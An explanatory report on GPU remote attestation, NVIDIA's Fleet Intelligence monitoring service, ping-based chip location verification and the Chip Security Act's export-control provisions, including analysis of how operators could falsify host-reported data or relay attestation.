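The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) performs these checks for the customer in the cloud. It receives the GPU's evidence, obtains the reference values and certificate statuses, and returns the result as a signed token in a standard format, the Entity Attestation Token. The token contains the nonce, an overall verdict and a digest of the detailed results for each GPU.

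The signature matters when the relying party is remote. A hospital cannot rely on a rented server's unsigned claim that attestation passed, but it can check NVIDIA's signature on an NRAS token itself.

NVIDIA customers can instead run the comparison on their own machines with the local verifier, or install Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as suitable for sites without internet access.

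| | NRAS | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | NVIDIA | Customer | Customer |
| Reference values and certificate status | From NVIDIA | From NVIDIA | From NVIDIA, stored on site |
| NVIDIA's rating for security | Highest | High | High |

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* gives these ratings. Whether they are right depends on whom the customer distrusts. Having the check done elsewhere helps a customer who distrusts its own servers, but checking locally does little for one who distrusts NVIDIA, because NVIDIA still supplies the certificates, reference values and revocation answers.

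The same page describes local checking as having "zero network dependencies after setup", but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the company's RIM and status services among the components a local check uses. A verifier could work offline with saved copies of their data. The reference values for a given release would remain usable, but a saved revocation answer becomes less reliable as it ages. Trust Outpost has the same problem if nobody refreshes its stored data.

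According to its *Introduction* to NRAS, NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. The RIM Service has the same privacy notice, so switching to the local verifier does not necessarily avoid this collection.

### A worked example with an outdated VBIOS

Suppose a hospital rents a Blackwell GPU and requests a report before sending patient data. The GPU runs driver release 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.C5.00.12, while the newest VBIOS is 97.00.D9.00.35. The report is invented, but its version numbers follow NVIDIA's format.

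The hospital is considering two policies. The strict one accepts only the newest VBIOS. The lenient one accepts any version with a valid reference file from NVIDIA.

| Check | Result | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Matches | Pass | Pass |
| Signature on the report | Valid | Pass | Pass |
| Five certificates | Valid, none revoked | Pass | Pass |
| Secure boot and debugging | On and off, respectively | Pass | Pass |
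| Driver-loaded firmware | Matches the file for 590.48.01 | Pass | Pass |
| VBIOS | Matches the file for C5, but is outdated | Fail | Pass |
| **Verdict** | | **Reject** | **Accept** |

The report is accurate under both policies, and NVIDIA's overall result would be positive. Relabelling the VBIOS as D9 would not help the data centre, because it would break the signature. Even if the signature stayed valid, the verifier would download the D9 reference file, and the old measurement would not match it.

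The hospital should choose the strict policy if the newer version fixes a serious flaw, such as one that exposes the attestation key. If D9 only adds support for another memory part, rejecting C5 gains little, and the hospital may have to wait for the data centre to update the firmware.

NVIDIA can also make the decision harder to overlook. If it suspects a flaw in C5, it can put the certificate for the C5 reference file on hold, a form of revocation. The verifier then rejects C5 unless the customer has chosen to accept certificates on hold. That setting is off by default, according to a copy of NVIDIA's instructions published by Socket, a software-security company. If the customer turns it on, the result includes a warning, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

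Customers write such policies in Rego, a policy language, and mistakes are easy to make. An example in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* is meant to confirm that all measurements match. It tests the field "measres", which contains either "success" or "fail". But Rego treats any value except false as true, so the text "fail" also satisfies the rule. Another part of the software may still catch the mismatch, but the rule should require the field to equal "success".

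### Checking the CPU and the GPU together

The GPU's report leaves out the main part of the driver, which runs on the CPU. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described modifying NVIDIA's kernel driver, loading it and finding that attestation still passed. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself.

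This is a serious omission for a customer with secrets, because the driver holds the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU. In full confidential mode, the driver also refuses all workloads until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). A modified driver could ignore that rule.

Evidence from the CPU can fill the gap. Intel and AMD processors with confidential computing measure a virtual machine as it starts and sign a report on it. If the measurement covers the driver, the customer can detect a modified driver. The developer in the thread pointed out that covering the driver may require Linux features that check files as the system loads them, because the driver can load after the processor takes its first measurements.

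Composite attestation checks both sets of evidence and combines the results. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, does it as follows:

1. Client software in the virtual machine collects a signed report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU.
2. It sends both to Intel.
3. Intel verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS.
4. NRAS returns its token, and Intel checks the signature.
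5. Intel issues its own signed token with both results inside.

Intel warns that if NRAS is unavailable, the customer gets no token at all. Intel can run NVIDIA's verifier itself, but it still needs reference values and certificate statuses from NVIDIA.

By default, Intel issues a token even if the machine's evidence fails the customer's policy, and lists the failed policy in the token. Software that releases a decryption key for any valid token would therefore release it to a machine that failed.

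### Tying the two reports together

Two valid reports could come from different machines. Intel's description allows the GPU to be "local or remote". Sending the same nonce to both devices shows that both replies are fresh, but not that the devices are connected to each other.

The connection has to come from the encryption keys. When the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret, SPDM lets the GPU sign the messages they exchange. The driver can then confirm that the GPU at the other end is the one that signed the attestation report. The virtual machine can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's report, which has a field for this. Someone who trusts the measured driver can then conclude that this virtual machine sends its data to this GPU.

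Even this does not prove that the two are in the same machine. A host could forward the encrypted traffic over a network to a genuine GPU in another building. The hospital might not mind, because its data would stay encrypted along the way, but it would matter to a regulator who wants to know how many GPUs are at a site.

In a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both from NVIDIA, listed binding separate components together "to prevent relay and substitution attacks" among the problems the industry still has to solve.

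### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper mode requires attestation of its four switch chips as well as the GPUs, because the GPUs exchange unencrypted data through the switches and a tampered switch could read it. A GPU's attestation results can also list the switches it is physically connected to. The verifier can compare these lists with the switches that sent reports and notice if someone has substituted one.

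A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 trays, plus switches and network cards. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so covering all 72 would take nine requests, and someone would have to show that all nine results came from the same rack.

Harmless attestation failures become more likely as the number of processors grows. If each processor has an independent 0.1% chance of failing for a reason such as repaired memory, the chance that at least one of n processors fails is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 0.8% for eight GPUs and about 10% for 108 processors. The policy for a rack must specify whether one failure blocks the whole rack or only removes the affected tray.

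The devices in a rack can also change during operation. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin's switch trays so that technicians can replace them and update their software while the rack keeps running. A check at start-up doesn't cover a switch installed later, so the verifier needs a list of the devices that belong in the rack and has to check again whenever that list changes.

Reference values for GPUs use an older format called SWID, while NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a newer one, CoRIM, for switches and network cards. Nertney and Gilson complain of inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

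### Through the host or through the management network

The exchange described so far is in-band attestation, in which every message passes through the host and its driver. Out-of-band attestation uses the server's baseboard management controller and its separate network connection, so it can work even when the operating system is compromised or has not started.

NVIDIA documents this method for the switch tray of a GB200 rack, a Blackwell system. Five external roots of trust on the tray report on firmware for the management controller, the processor, a programmable chip and two switches. A verifier logs in to the controller over the management network and lists the roots of trust using Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. It then fetches a certificate chain, sends a nonce and requests signed measurements. The controller collects the measurements over SPDM, and the verifier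 downloads the result when it is ready.

The controller does not have the signing keys, so it cannot change a report undetected. But it can withhold one, and the verifier cannot see how the controller gathered the evidence inside the tray. The verifier should supply its own nonce, because one of NVIDIA's commands lets the controller generate the nonce if the caller does not. A compromised controller could then return an old report with its old nonce.

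Out-of-band evidence for this tray mostly covers the firmware images in flash memory, and a component that has not restarted since an update may still be running an earlier image. The controller also cannot read the measurements of the switch's operating-system loader, which are in a TPM, so the verifier has to fetch them through other network ports.

A cloud customer can usually run in-band attestation inside its own virtual machine. It needs this method because only the in-band exchange can tie the GPU to that virtual machine's encryption keys. Out-of-band attestation requires a login to the management network, which the data centre's operator controls. An operator can use it to check thousands of machines without interrupting their work, and NVIDIA is extending out-of-band attestation to fleet monitoring. A regulator would need the operator's cooperation for either method.

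### What a successful check establishes

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, although its 2025 release notes recommend repeating it regularly. The result describes the GPU at the time of the report, so it should include that time. The verifier can work out the time from its own clock, because the report must have been signed after the verifier created the nonce and before the report arrived.

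The wording should also refer to someone with access to the key rather than to the GPU, because a signature alone cannot rule out a stolen key. Suppose the hospital's verifier sent its nonce at 14:05:31 and received the report one second later. If every check succeeded, the hospital could state:

> Between 14:05:31 and 14:05:32 UTC on 5 December 2026, someone with access to the attestation key that NVIDIA's certificates assign to this GPU signed a report containing our nonce. The report's measurements matched the values NVIDIA published for driver release 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.C5.00.12. NVIDIA's status service listed none of the certificates we checked as revoked.

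## What does the verification software supplied by chip vendors do?

An attestation report describes one GPU at one moment. A company that runs thousands of GPUs needs all their attestation results in one place, next to information about each server's health, and an export regulator also wants to know where the chips are. NVIDIA's product for this is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. It consists of a small background program (an agent) on each server and a cloud service that NVIDIA operates.

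### From optional tool to requirement

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping data centres running. Operators would use it to find overheating GPUs, failing parts and spikes in power use. NVIDIA did not mention export controls in the announcement, but said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

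The same month, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated another use of the software, a feature that could indicate which country a chip was operating in (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, carried by The Standard). An NVIDIA official told Reuters that the software would estimate the chip's location from delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers. The White House and members of both main parties in Congress had called for measures against chip smuggling, while China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned NVIDIA about possible hidden access.

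NVIDIA (2026) had published the agent's code by 3 March, under a licence that lets anyone modify it. The service became generally available in May, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. Early users included Lambda and IREN, which rent out GPUs.

By November, the service was no longer optional for some providers. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware), citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in that region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA cloud partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning cloud companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out GPUs. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security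 (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. In the announcement, NVIDIA gives no start date and does not explain what happens to a provider that refuses.

Providers have a commercial reason to accept. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that earlier that month BIS began requiring a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval.

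NVIDIA says the service monitors over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" that NVIDIA runs in its own DGX Cloud. Some of the monitored GPUs may be older models that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest.

### The agent and the data it sends

An administrator installs the agent as an ordinary Linux package, or through Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. The administrator then enrols the server with an access token from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that the agent exchanges this token for the credentials it needs to send data. From then on it works to three schedules, for which NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives these defaults:

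| Data | Default interval | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 minute | Temperature, power, utilisation, errors |
| Inventory | 1 hour | GPU serial numbers, driver version, processor type |
| Attestation | 24 hours | Signed firmware measurements |

NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information* lists what the service can hold about each server, including the serial numbers of the GPUs and their chassis, the operating system, the disks and how full they are, and the server's network addresses. The list has no field for the customer's models or training data, and NVIDIA states that the agent collects only "machine telemetry and state data". NVIDIA can still see, minute by minute, how busy a customer's GPUs are. An early version of the service kept data for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

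The agent relies on three other NVIDIA tools. GPUd monitors the health of the GPUs and the server, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads the GPUs' sensors and error counters, and the Attestation SDK requests the signed reports. NVIDIA describes all three as open source, but its *RPM Installation* requires a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name, so some of the code that produces the readings may be closed. Customers can read the agent's code or have the agent write a sample of its output to a file. They cannot inspect the cloud service, because it runs on NVIDIA's servers.

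According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a temperature reading passes from the GPU to the driver, NVML (a library for querying GPUs), DCGM and finally the agent. Everything after the GPU is software on the host, so a person with administrator rights can change the reading at any of those points.

### Daily attestation and the dashboard

For attestation, the agent gets a nonce from an NVIDIA server and requests a signed report from each GPU. It sends the evidence to NRAS, the remote attestation service described earlier, which returns a pass or a fail. Operators can also start a check at any time.

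Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It monitors Hopper GPUs without attesting them. Version 1.4 added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, but the service does not attest those either.

Hopper is excluded even though Gu and colleagues recorded an H100 producing attestation reports. Their GPU was in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's installation instructions limit Fleet Intelligence's attestation to systems outside that mode. This restriction also affects newer GPUs. If a provider switches a Blackwell GPU into confidential mode for a hospital, the hospital can still attest the GPU, but Fleet Intelligence can't. A provider may therefore have to choose between offering a customer confidential computing and giving an export auditor a signed record of the same GPU.

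Operators see the results in a web dashboard. Selecting a machine shows its software versions, graphs of temperature and power, current alerts and the result of the integrity check, which can be "Verified", "Unverified", "Degraded", "Pending", "Unsupported" or "Unknown". An auditor should read the detailed results as well as this label, because the data format allows them to disagree. NVIDIA's sample record for programmers, which is obviously filler, marks a machine "Verified" even though its overall attestation result is false and its nonce does not match.

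### Chip-signed, host-reported and server-inferred data

NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists information from three sources in a single inventory record. How far an auditor can rely on each entry depends on its source.

| | Chip-signed | Host-reported | Server-inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPU identity, firmware measurements | Temperature, utilisation, serial numbers, GPU count | City, country, coordinates |
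| Comes from | The GPU's attestation key | The driver, DCGM and the agent | NVIDIA's servers |
| Ways to falsify it | Steal the key or exploit the firmware | Change software on the host | Disguise the network connection |

Two entries in the record look like locations, but they have different sources. The compute zone is a label, such as the name of a data centre or country, that the customer passes to the agent at enrolment. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that operators can no longer assign it in the dashboard, but the person who enrols the server can still type anything. The city and coordinates appear to come from NVIDIA, since the agent has no location setting. This fits what the official told Reuters about servers that measure delays. The record also contains the server's public internet address, which is another common basis for estimating location.

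The following example shows how a dishonest operator could falsify host-reported data while the chip-signed data stays valid. Suppose a provider has eight Blackwell GPUs in one server and has told an auditor that they are mostly idle. In fact, it rents them around the clock to a company that may not legally use them. The provider downloads the agent's public code, adds a few lines that replace the real readings with those of an idle server, and installs the modified version. The figures here are invented:

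| Entry | True value | Value in NVIDIA's record |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 96% | 2% |
| Power per GPU | 950 W | 140 W |
| Temperature | 72 °C | 33 °C |
| GPU identity | Genuine | Genuine, signature valid |
| Firmware measurements | Match the reference values | Match the reference values |

When the daily attestation is due, the modified agent forwards NVIDIA's nonce to the GPUs without interfering. The GPUs sign accurate reports, and NRAS accepts them. The dashboard then displays a correct "Verified" next to a false utilisation of 2%. Attestation does not detect the modified agent because the GPU measures its own firmware and not software on the host, which is also why it missed the modified driver in the forum case described earlier.

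NVIDIA could make these readings harder to falsify. Versions 1.8 and 1.9 of the service refer to an out-of-band collector, which gathers health data without using the agent on the host. A provider would have to falsify both sets of readings consistently, though it also controls the management network that carries the second set. A stronger remedy would be for the GPU's firmware to include a utilisation counter in the report it signs, because the host could then withhold the figure but not change it.

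Reporting too many GPUs is already difficult. If the provider sells two of the eight GPUs and keeps reporting eight, only six can sign the next nonce, unless the provider keeps a network connection to the other two and forwards the nonce to them. Reporting too few is much easier. The provider can leave a server out, because attestation can show that a GPU exists but not that there are no others.

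Exported reports can blur the difference between these kinds of data. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to get the inventory as a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA, and they can also request a signed spreadsheet. The signature stops the provider from editing the file before giving it to an auditor. It covers the entire file, including the false utilisation figure, so it proves only that NVIDIA's service produced the report. Customers can also filter the report by compute zone, machine group, tag or date before NVIDIA signs it, so an auditor who receives a signed file has to ask which filters the provider used or get the full inventory directly from NVIDIA.

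### Three meanings of "embedded"

Public discussion often treats Fleet Intelligence as part of the chip. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the new requirement under a page title that refers to "hardware-level location tracking". People also describe tracking or verification as "embedded" in a GPU, which can mean that it is built into the silicon, included in the firmware the vendor signs, or only installed on the server by the customer. Whether an owner can remove it depends on which of these is true.

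| Component | Where it is | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's device identity key and boot ROM; Caliptra's hardware | Silicon | Cannot remove it |
| The firmware that produces the GPU's signed report | Signed firmware | Can install another version that NVIDIA has signed |
| Fleet Intelligence agent, DCGM, Attestation SDK | Installed on the host | Can modify or remove it |
| NRAS and the Fleet Intelligence cloud service | NVIDIA's servers | Can stop sending data to it |

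Fleet Intelligence is thus customer-installed software that uses a key in the silicon. The key lets NVIDIA recognise a particular GPU, but only when software on the server requests a signature from the GPU and sends it to NVIDIA. This design is consistent with NVIDIA's statement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, since the location estimate depends on a program that the customer chooses to run. The agent's public code cannot show whether the chips contain anything NVIDIA has not disclosed.

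### When the agent stops reporting

An administrator can remove the agent with one command. Another command, "unenroll", leaves the agent installed but deletes its credentials, so it stops sending data. An administrator can also turn off only attestation, or lengthen the time between checks. NVIDIA's configuration page lists a minimum interval of five minutes but no maximum. The November statement does not specify which settings the affected providers must use.

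None of this should stop the GPU from working. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and says the software cannot change a GPU's configuration or operation. People would have to impose any consequences; NVIDIA, for example, could withhold partner status or future sales. NVIDIA also inspects customers' sites to confirm that delivered products are still there.

The cloud service marks a server as offline when its agent stops making contact, and records the time of the last contact. By default, each upload covers only the previous minute of metrics and events, so a long interruption probably leaves a permanent gap in the record. Since version 1.7, operators can configure the service to remove machines automatically after a set period offline. Inventory reports still list those machines with their removal dates, which is useful to an auditor looking for missing GPUs.

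A server may stop reporting because of a broken network link, routine decommissioning or the theft of its GPUs, and the service cannot determine which. Someone has to compare the missing servers with sales records and ask the provider to explain.

A server can also appear to be online after its GPUs have been removed. The host reports the agent's regular signal that it is running, so a dishonest operator can keep sending it. If a GPU passes attestation at 09:00 on Monday and someone removes it an hour later, the record could still read "Verified" until 09:00 on Tuesday with the default interval. A shorter interval would reduce this delay but increase traffic to NRAS.

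Sites without an internet connection can run the agent in an offline mode that writes health data to files. The host itself reports everything in these files unless the operator adds separate attestation evidence. NVIDIA's servers cannot reach these machines, so they cannot time their replies.

The requirement also applies only to the companies it names. A broker who buys GPUs through a shell company and sends them to a forbidden customer has no reason to enrol them. Fleet Intelligence can help here only if the GPUs first went to an enrolled provider, because that provider's inventory would then show fewer GPUs than it should.

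### Observing the host from a separate chip

An operator can run checks on a chip that starts separately from the host, instead of trusting an agent on the host. NVIDIA's BlueField is a network card with its own processor and operating system. NVIDIA's *Platform Management Interface* describes a management controller on the card that administrators can query over a secure web connection. According to *NVIDIA Attestation*, an unofficial wiki, NVIDIA's DOCA App Shield software inspects the state of the host or a virtual machine from the BlueField. An intruder who takes over the host's operating system could alter the Fleet Intelligence agent, but would also have to break into the BlueField to keep its checks from detecting the intrusion. These checks protect much less against a dishonest owner, who controls the card's password and can unplug the card. The BlueField also should not be able to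 read the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine, and inspecting the host does not show what is happening inside the GPU.

### Intel, Google and AMD

Intel's nearest equivalent to Fleet Intelligence is Trust Authority, the attestation service described earlier. Both rely on software that the customer installs, but Trust Authority checks a machine when someone requests a token, while Fleet Intelligence keeps an ongoing record of a fleet.

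In its own data centres, Google automatically blocks a server that started with the wrong software from joining the network, which it can do because it owns both the servers and the network. Fleet Intelligence only shows the operator a warning on a dashboard, and the operator has to decide what to do. NVIDIA does not control the servers or network of a provider in Malaysia, and a provider that dislikes the result can disconnect the agent and keep using the GPUs.

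AMD could match the host-reported part of Fleet Intelligence with ordinary software that collects temperatures and error counts. To match the chip-signed part, AMD would need a device identity key and signed measurements, neither of which its MI400 announcement mentions.

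## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is within a certain distance of a known server, though not exactly where it is. Ping-based location verification times the chip's signed reply to a message from that server, because a quick reply must have come from nearby. A satellite-navigation receiver in the chip's own server would not prove its location, because the owner could feed the receiver false signals, and real ones often fail to get through a data centre's roof.

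### From a round trip to a distance

The check needs a landmark, which is a server in a known place, run by someone the verifier trusts. It works as follows:

1. The landmark generates a nonce, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its own key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature and the chip's certificates.

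The signal has covered the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip between the landmark and the chip takes 8 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km from the landmark.

Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km/s, faster than light travels through fibre, so an owner with a chain of microwave towers could reply within 8 ms from nearly 1,200 km away. A verifier who expects an owner to use such a chain should calculate with the higher speed and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

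### What 50-mile accuracy requires

The CAIS Action Fund is an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill to require checks on exported AI chips. In CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the group claims that this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. Turning the formula round gives the time available:

round-trip time = 2 × 80 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.8 ms

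Those 0.8 ms have to cover the cable, the routers, the host and the chip's work. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. A reply that takes 200 ms gives a radius of 20,000 km, which is half the Earth's circumference, so it rules out no location on Earth.

Measuring the time is easy. Ordinary servers can time events to within a few microseconds, and an error of 10 microseconds changes the calculated distance by only 1 km. Signing the reply is harder, because a small security processor may need several milliseconds to produce a signature. A full attestation report is poorly suited to a timed reply because it also has to pass through the driver.

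The landmark can subtract the signing time, but only the shortest time the chip could possibly take. Suppose signing normally takes 5 ms and the landmark subtracts all of it. An owner who gets the chip to sign in 3 ms gains 2 ms, enough to move the chip 200 km further away undetected.

A better design takes the signature out of the timed exchange. The chip and the landmark first agree on a secret through signed messages, much as a GPU and its driver can. The landmark then sends a nonce, and the chip replies with a keyed hash of the nonce and the secret, which takes far less time to compute than a signature. The secret must stay inside the chip, so the chip's firmware has to compute the reply. The CAIS Action Fund is probably right that a software update could add this, but for this design the update would have to include firmware signed by the vendor.

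### What the root of trust adds

Suppose a provider licensed to run GPUs in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, secretly ships them to Shenzhen, China, and leaves an ordinary PC behind. If the landmark accepted unsigned replies, the PC could answer in 1 ms and the GPUs would appear to still be in Johor Bahru.

If the reply must be signed with the GPU's key, the PC has to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the answer. The two cities are about 2,600 km apart, so the detour adds at least 26 ms over fibre. The GPU cannot sign the reply before it receives the nonce, so relaying can only add delay, which makes the chip look further from the landmark than it is.

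A copied key defeats the method. If the provider extracts a GPU's key and puts it on the PC, the PC can sign within a millisecond while the GPU works in Shenzhen. The calculation then correctly gives the distance to the PC rather than to the GPU. The method is therefore only as strong as the chip's resistance to key extraction by an owner with physical access.

### Detours, landmarks and false alarms

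Cables rarely run in a straight line. A chip 300 km from the landmark might be connected to it by 500 km of cable, and a signal would take 5 ms to travel there and back. If the routers and the chip add 3 ms, the total is 8 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 800 km. Since these delays always increase the estimate, the landmark can repeat the check many times and keep the shortest result. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

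How much accuracy a regulator needs depends on the site. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Johor Bahru, so a landmark in Johor Bahru could rule out Hainan if a chip replied in under 19 ms, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or under about 12 ms, assuming they travel at the speed of light in air. Fifty-mile accuracy is unnecessary there. If a data centre is 100 km from the border of a forbidden country, even a landmark beside the data centre would need a reply in less than 1 ms to rule that country out.

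Putting the landmark inside the data centre gives the shortest delay, but the owner could then ship the landmark to Shenzhen along with the GPUs. Such a landmark would need either protection against tampering or other landmarks that regularly check its position.

Round-trip time can show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it has moved away. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, describe it as one-sided evidence, because a host can add delay but cannot remove the signal's travel time. A fast reply to a landmark in Malaysia places the chip near it, but a slow reply could mean that the chip is in China, that the network is congested, or that the owner is delaying replies on purpose.

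False alarms add up quickly in a large fleet. If a regulator checks 100,000 GPUs once a day and 0.1% of the checks fail for harmless reasons, it will get 100 false alarms a day. Repeating each failed check an hour later would clear most of them if the causes were unrelated. But a damaged cable can make every GPU at a site fail its checks until someone repairs it, and a dishonest owner can falsely blame a damaged cable, so at some point the regulator has to send an inspector.

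### Field tests on rented GPUs

The CAIS Action Fund mentions working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100 but gives no measurements from them. Alpay and Alpay published measurements from rented GPUs. Their method needs neither a vendor key nor administrator rights.

One test measured round-trip times between a machine in Sofia and public landmarks, 30 of which gave usable results. Tests of a B200 and a V100, both NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices, to time connections towards the rented machine. Each test also checked whether the timings would rule out 11 false locations.

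| Machine | Landmarks used | Tightest radius | Result for the claimed site | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The nearest device to the B200 received a reply in 0.79 ms, which gives the radius of 79 km. So the 50-mile figure is achievable on a real network if a landmark is close enough. But the rented machine only had to answer a connection request, which doesn't require a signature. If signing had added 5 ms that the verifier couldn't subtract, the same test would have given a radius of 579 km.

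The false sites were also easy to rule out. In the Sofia test they included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, but the timings still could not exclude Reykjavik. It is much harder for a regulator to distinguish a permitted site from a forbidden one just across a border. The tests did not include a host trying to deceive the landmarks.

One more device took part in the B200 test, but it reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered position, most likely because that position was wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded its result because it conflicted with the other 168. A regulator with only three landmarks would have more trouble telling which one was wrong, so it needs to confirm their positions itself.

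### Identifying a chip without a vendor key

To identify the GPU itself, Alpay and Alpay ran a program that times how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The pattern of delays serves as a fingerprint. This pattern stayed almost constant through six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles.

The program distinguished this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but the two are different models with different numbers of processing units. An export regulator would need to tell apart thousands of GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their test does not show this is possible, and they rely on earlier research for that claim.

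A similar test can identify the type of chip. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and access took about 278 cycles within one piece and 308 between the two. A V100 showed no such split. A customer who pays for a B200 could use this to check whether the provider has supplied an older model.

The fingerprint probably would not stop a determined owner from relaying, although Alpay and Alpay argue that it would because another machine could not reproduce the enrolled GPU's pattern. Scanning a whole B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so the scan cannot be part of a network reply that arrives in 0.79 ms. The timing and the fingerprint are therefore measured separately, and hashing them into one certificate shows only that nobody changed them afterwards. A PC in Johor Bahru could answer the network test while a GPU in Shenzhen runs the fingerprint program. The pattern isn't secret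 either, so an owner could record it and write software that returns plausible copies.

A regulator without access to a vendor key has other options, all with different weaknesses:

| Method | Link to a particular chip | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed ping, for comparison | Secret key in the chip | Copy the key |
| Fingerprint and unsigned ping | Pattern of memory delays | Answer the ping from another machine |
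| Internet address lookup | None | Send traffic through an approved country |
| On-site inspection | Serial number | Bring chips back for the visit or swap labels |

Alpay and Alpay say their method suits cooperative hosts and consider attestation with a hardware key stronger where it is available. Customers could use the method today to confirm that an honest but careless provider gave them the right machine.

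### The text of the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. As of 9 December 2026, it was part of the negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027, on which both chambers of Congress still had to vote. The provisions described here come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga, the Act's sponsor, offered for the defence bill in June. The negotiators may have changed the wording since.

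The June text covers products in the export-control categories for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and close equivalents. It applies only to those designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary processors and network switches. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The requirement takes effect when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it may not cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

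Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. These destinations include every country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The mechanism does not have to be on the chip. The options are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable
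- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

"Attestation" has its ordinary legal meaning here. A company would vouch for its chips after showing that it keeps continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal. The chips would not need to produce cryptographic signatures.

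The Secretary of Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so Commerce could accept a yearly audit from a provider in Norway and require daily pings from one in Malaysia. The Secretary may not use this text to impose a location requirement that would need physical changes to the hardware.

A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip, and a forbidden customer could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. The June text would have Commerce study ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement itself covers only diversion.

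### Deadlines, reports and kill switches

If the June provisions became law on 31 December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
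| Any requirement based on that study | 2 more years | 31 December 2030 |

The first mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, so Commerce could not wait for a new generation of chips. The later studies must estimate what it would cost an owner to defeat each method at scale, which is the most useful figure for comparing the methods.

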